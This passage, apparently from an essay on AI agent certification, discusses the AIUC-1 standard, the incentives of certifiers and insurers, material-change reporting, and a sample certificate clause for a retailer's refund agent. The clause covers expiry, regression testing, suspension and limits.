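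AIUC-1 covers both the agent and the organisation behind it. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* says the certificate shows that an organisation takes AI governance seriously and has implemented and tested its controls. All four firms sell AI agents, audits or related services, so their pages are better evidence of the standard's rules than of how well it works.

Three months is close to the interval calculated earlier for the retailer, though that figure came partly from invented inputs. Quarterly testing limits how long a change can go untested, but a change doesn't trigger a test. The retailer's whole configuration had four material changes a year, so the chance of at least one in any three-month gap is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. A buyer should therefore ask which model version, tools and data the certificate covers, when the latest quarterly test took place, and whether a new model requires a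 test before the next quarterly one is due.

AIUC's position resembles that of the Hartford boiler insurer. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* identifies AIUC as the standard's publisher, and the company also works in insurance, as its name suggests. An insurer that pays for failures has good reason to insist on careful tests, but a company that earns fees from certificates also has reason to issue them. The incentive to test carefully is strong only if the company bears a real share of the losses.

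Commercial insurance policies commonly require the customer to report a material change in the risk. There is little evidence of how insurers apply that condition to AI agents, and guessing is risky because there is no agreement on what counts as material. If the retailer's provider replaces its model in June and the agent overpays refunds in July, the insurer might argue that the retailer should have reported the change, even if the retailer didn't know about it. The retailer should ask the insurer to list reportable changes in the policy and to limit the duty to report to changes the retailer knew about or would have found through agreed checks.

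Some insurers may not want to cover the risk at all. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies.

### A validity clause for the refund agent

The retailer's certificate could combine a frozen configuration with a live status. A process certificate would make the retailer's change log more believable, and a change envelope could help with prompt edits, but neither would show that the agent stays within the refund limit. The certificate also needs a fixed end date, because the weekly checks can miss changes.

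The certifier might write:

1. **Claim.** On 2 March, the agent described in the attached record paid no refund above $200 in 60 scripted conversations in which a customer pressed for one. If those conversations are independent and typical of such attempts, the agent's true failure rate is probably below 6%.
2. **Record.** The attached record names the model snapshot and its settings. It contains hashes of the system prompt, tool descriptions, payment check, filter settings and help-centre articles. The certifier has verified these files but relies on the provider's word, and on spot checks, for the model.
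3. **Expiry.** This certificate ends on 31 May. It ends earlier if the provider retires or replaces the snapshot, or if the retailer switches models, raises the refund limit, adds a way to pay refunds, or removes the payment check or the filter.
4. **Changes that need a regression test.** The retailer must pass the agreed regression test before it changes the system prompt, the tool descriptions, or any article about refunds, fraud or customers' rights. It must compare the results with those of 2 March. It must run the full test after every 20 logged changes.
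5. **Changes that need only a log entry.** The retailer's staff may edit other help-centre articles if they record the date, the change and who made it.
6. **Suspension.** The certifier suspends this certificate if the agent pays a refund above the limit, if a customer finds a new way to obtain one, if the weekly endpoint check raises an alarm, or if eight days pass without a recorded check. It also suspends the certificate if the provider announces a change to its filters or serving software.
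7. **Urgent fixes.** The retailer may install a security fix before testing it. The certificate is then suspended until the agent passes the regression test.
8. **Effect of suspension or expiry.** A member of staff must approve every refund, including those already waiting, until the certifier restores or renews the certificate. The retailer must show the current status and the date of the last check wherever it displays this certificate.
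9. **Limits.** This certificate doesn't cover the accuracy of the agent's advice, customers in other countries or languages, or changes that the agreed checks can't detect.
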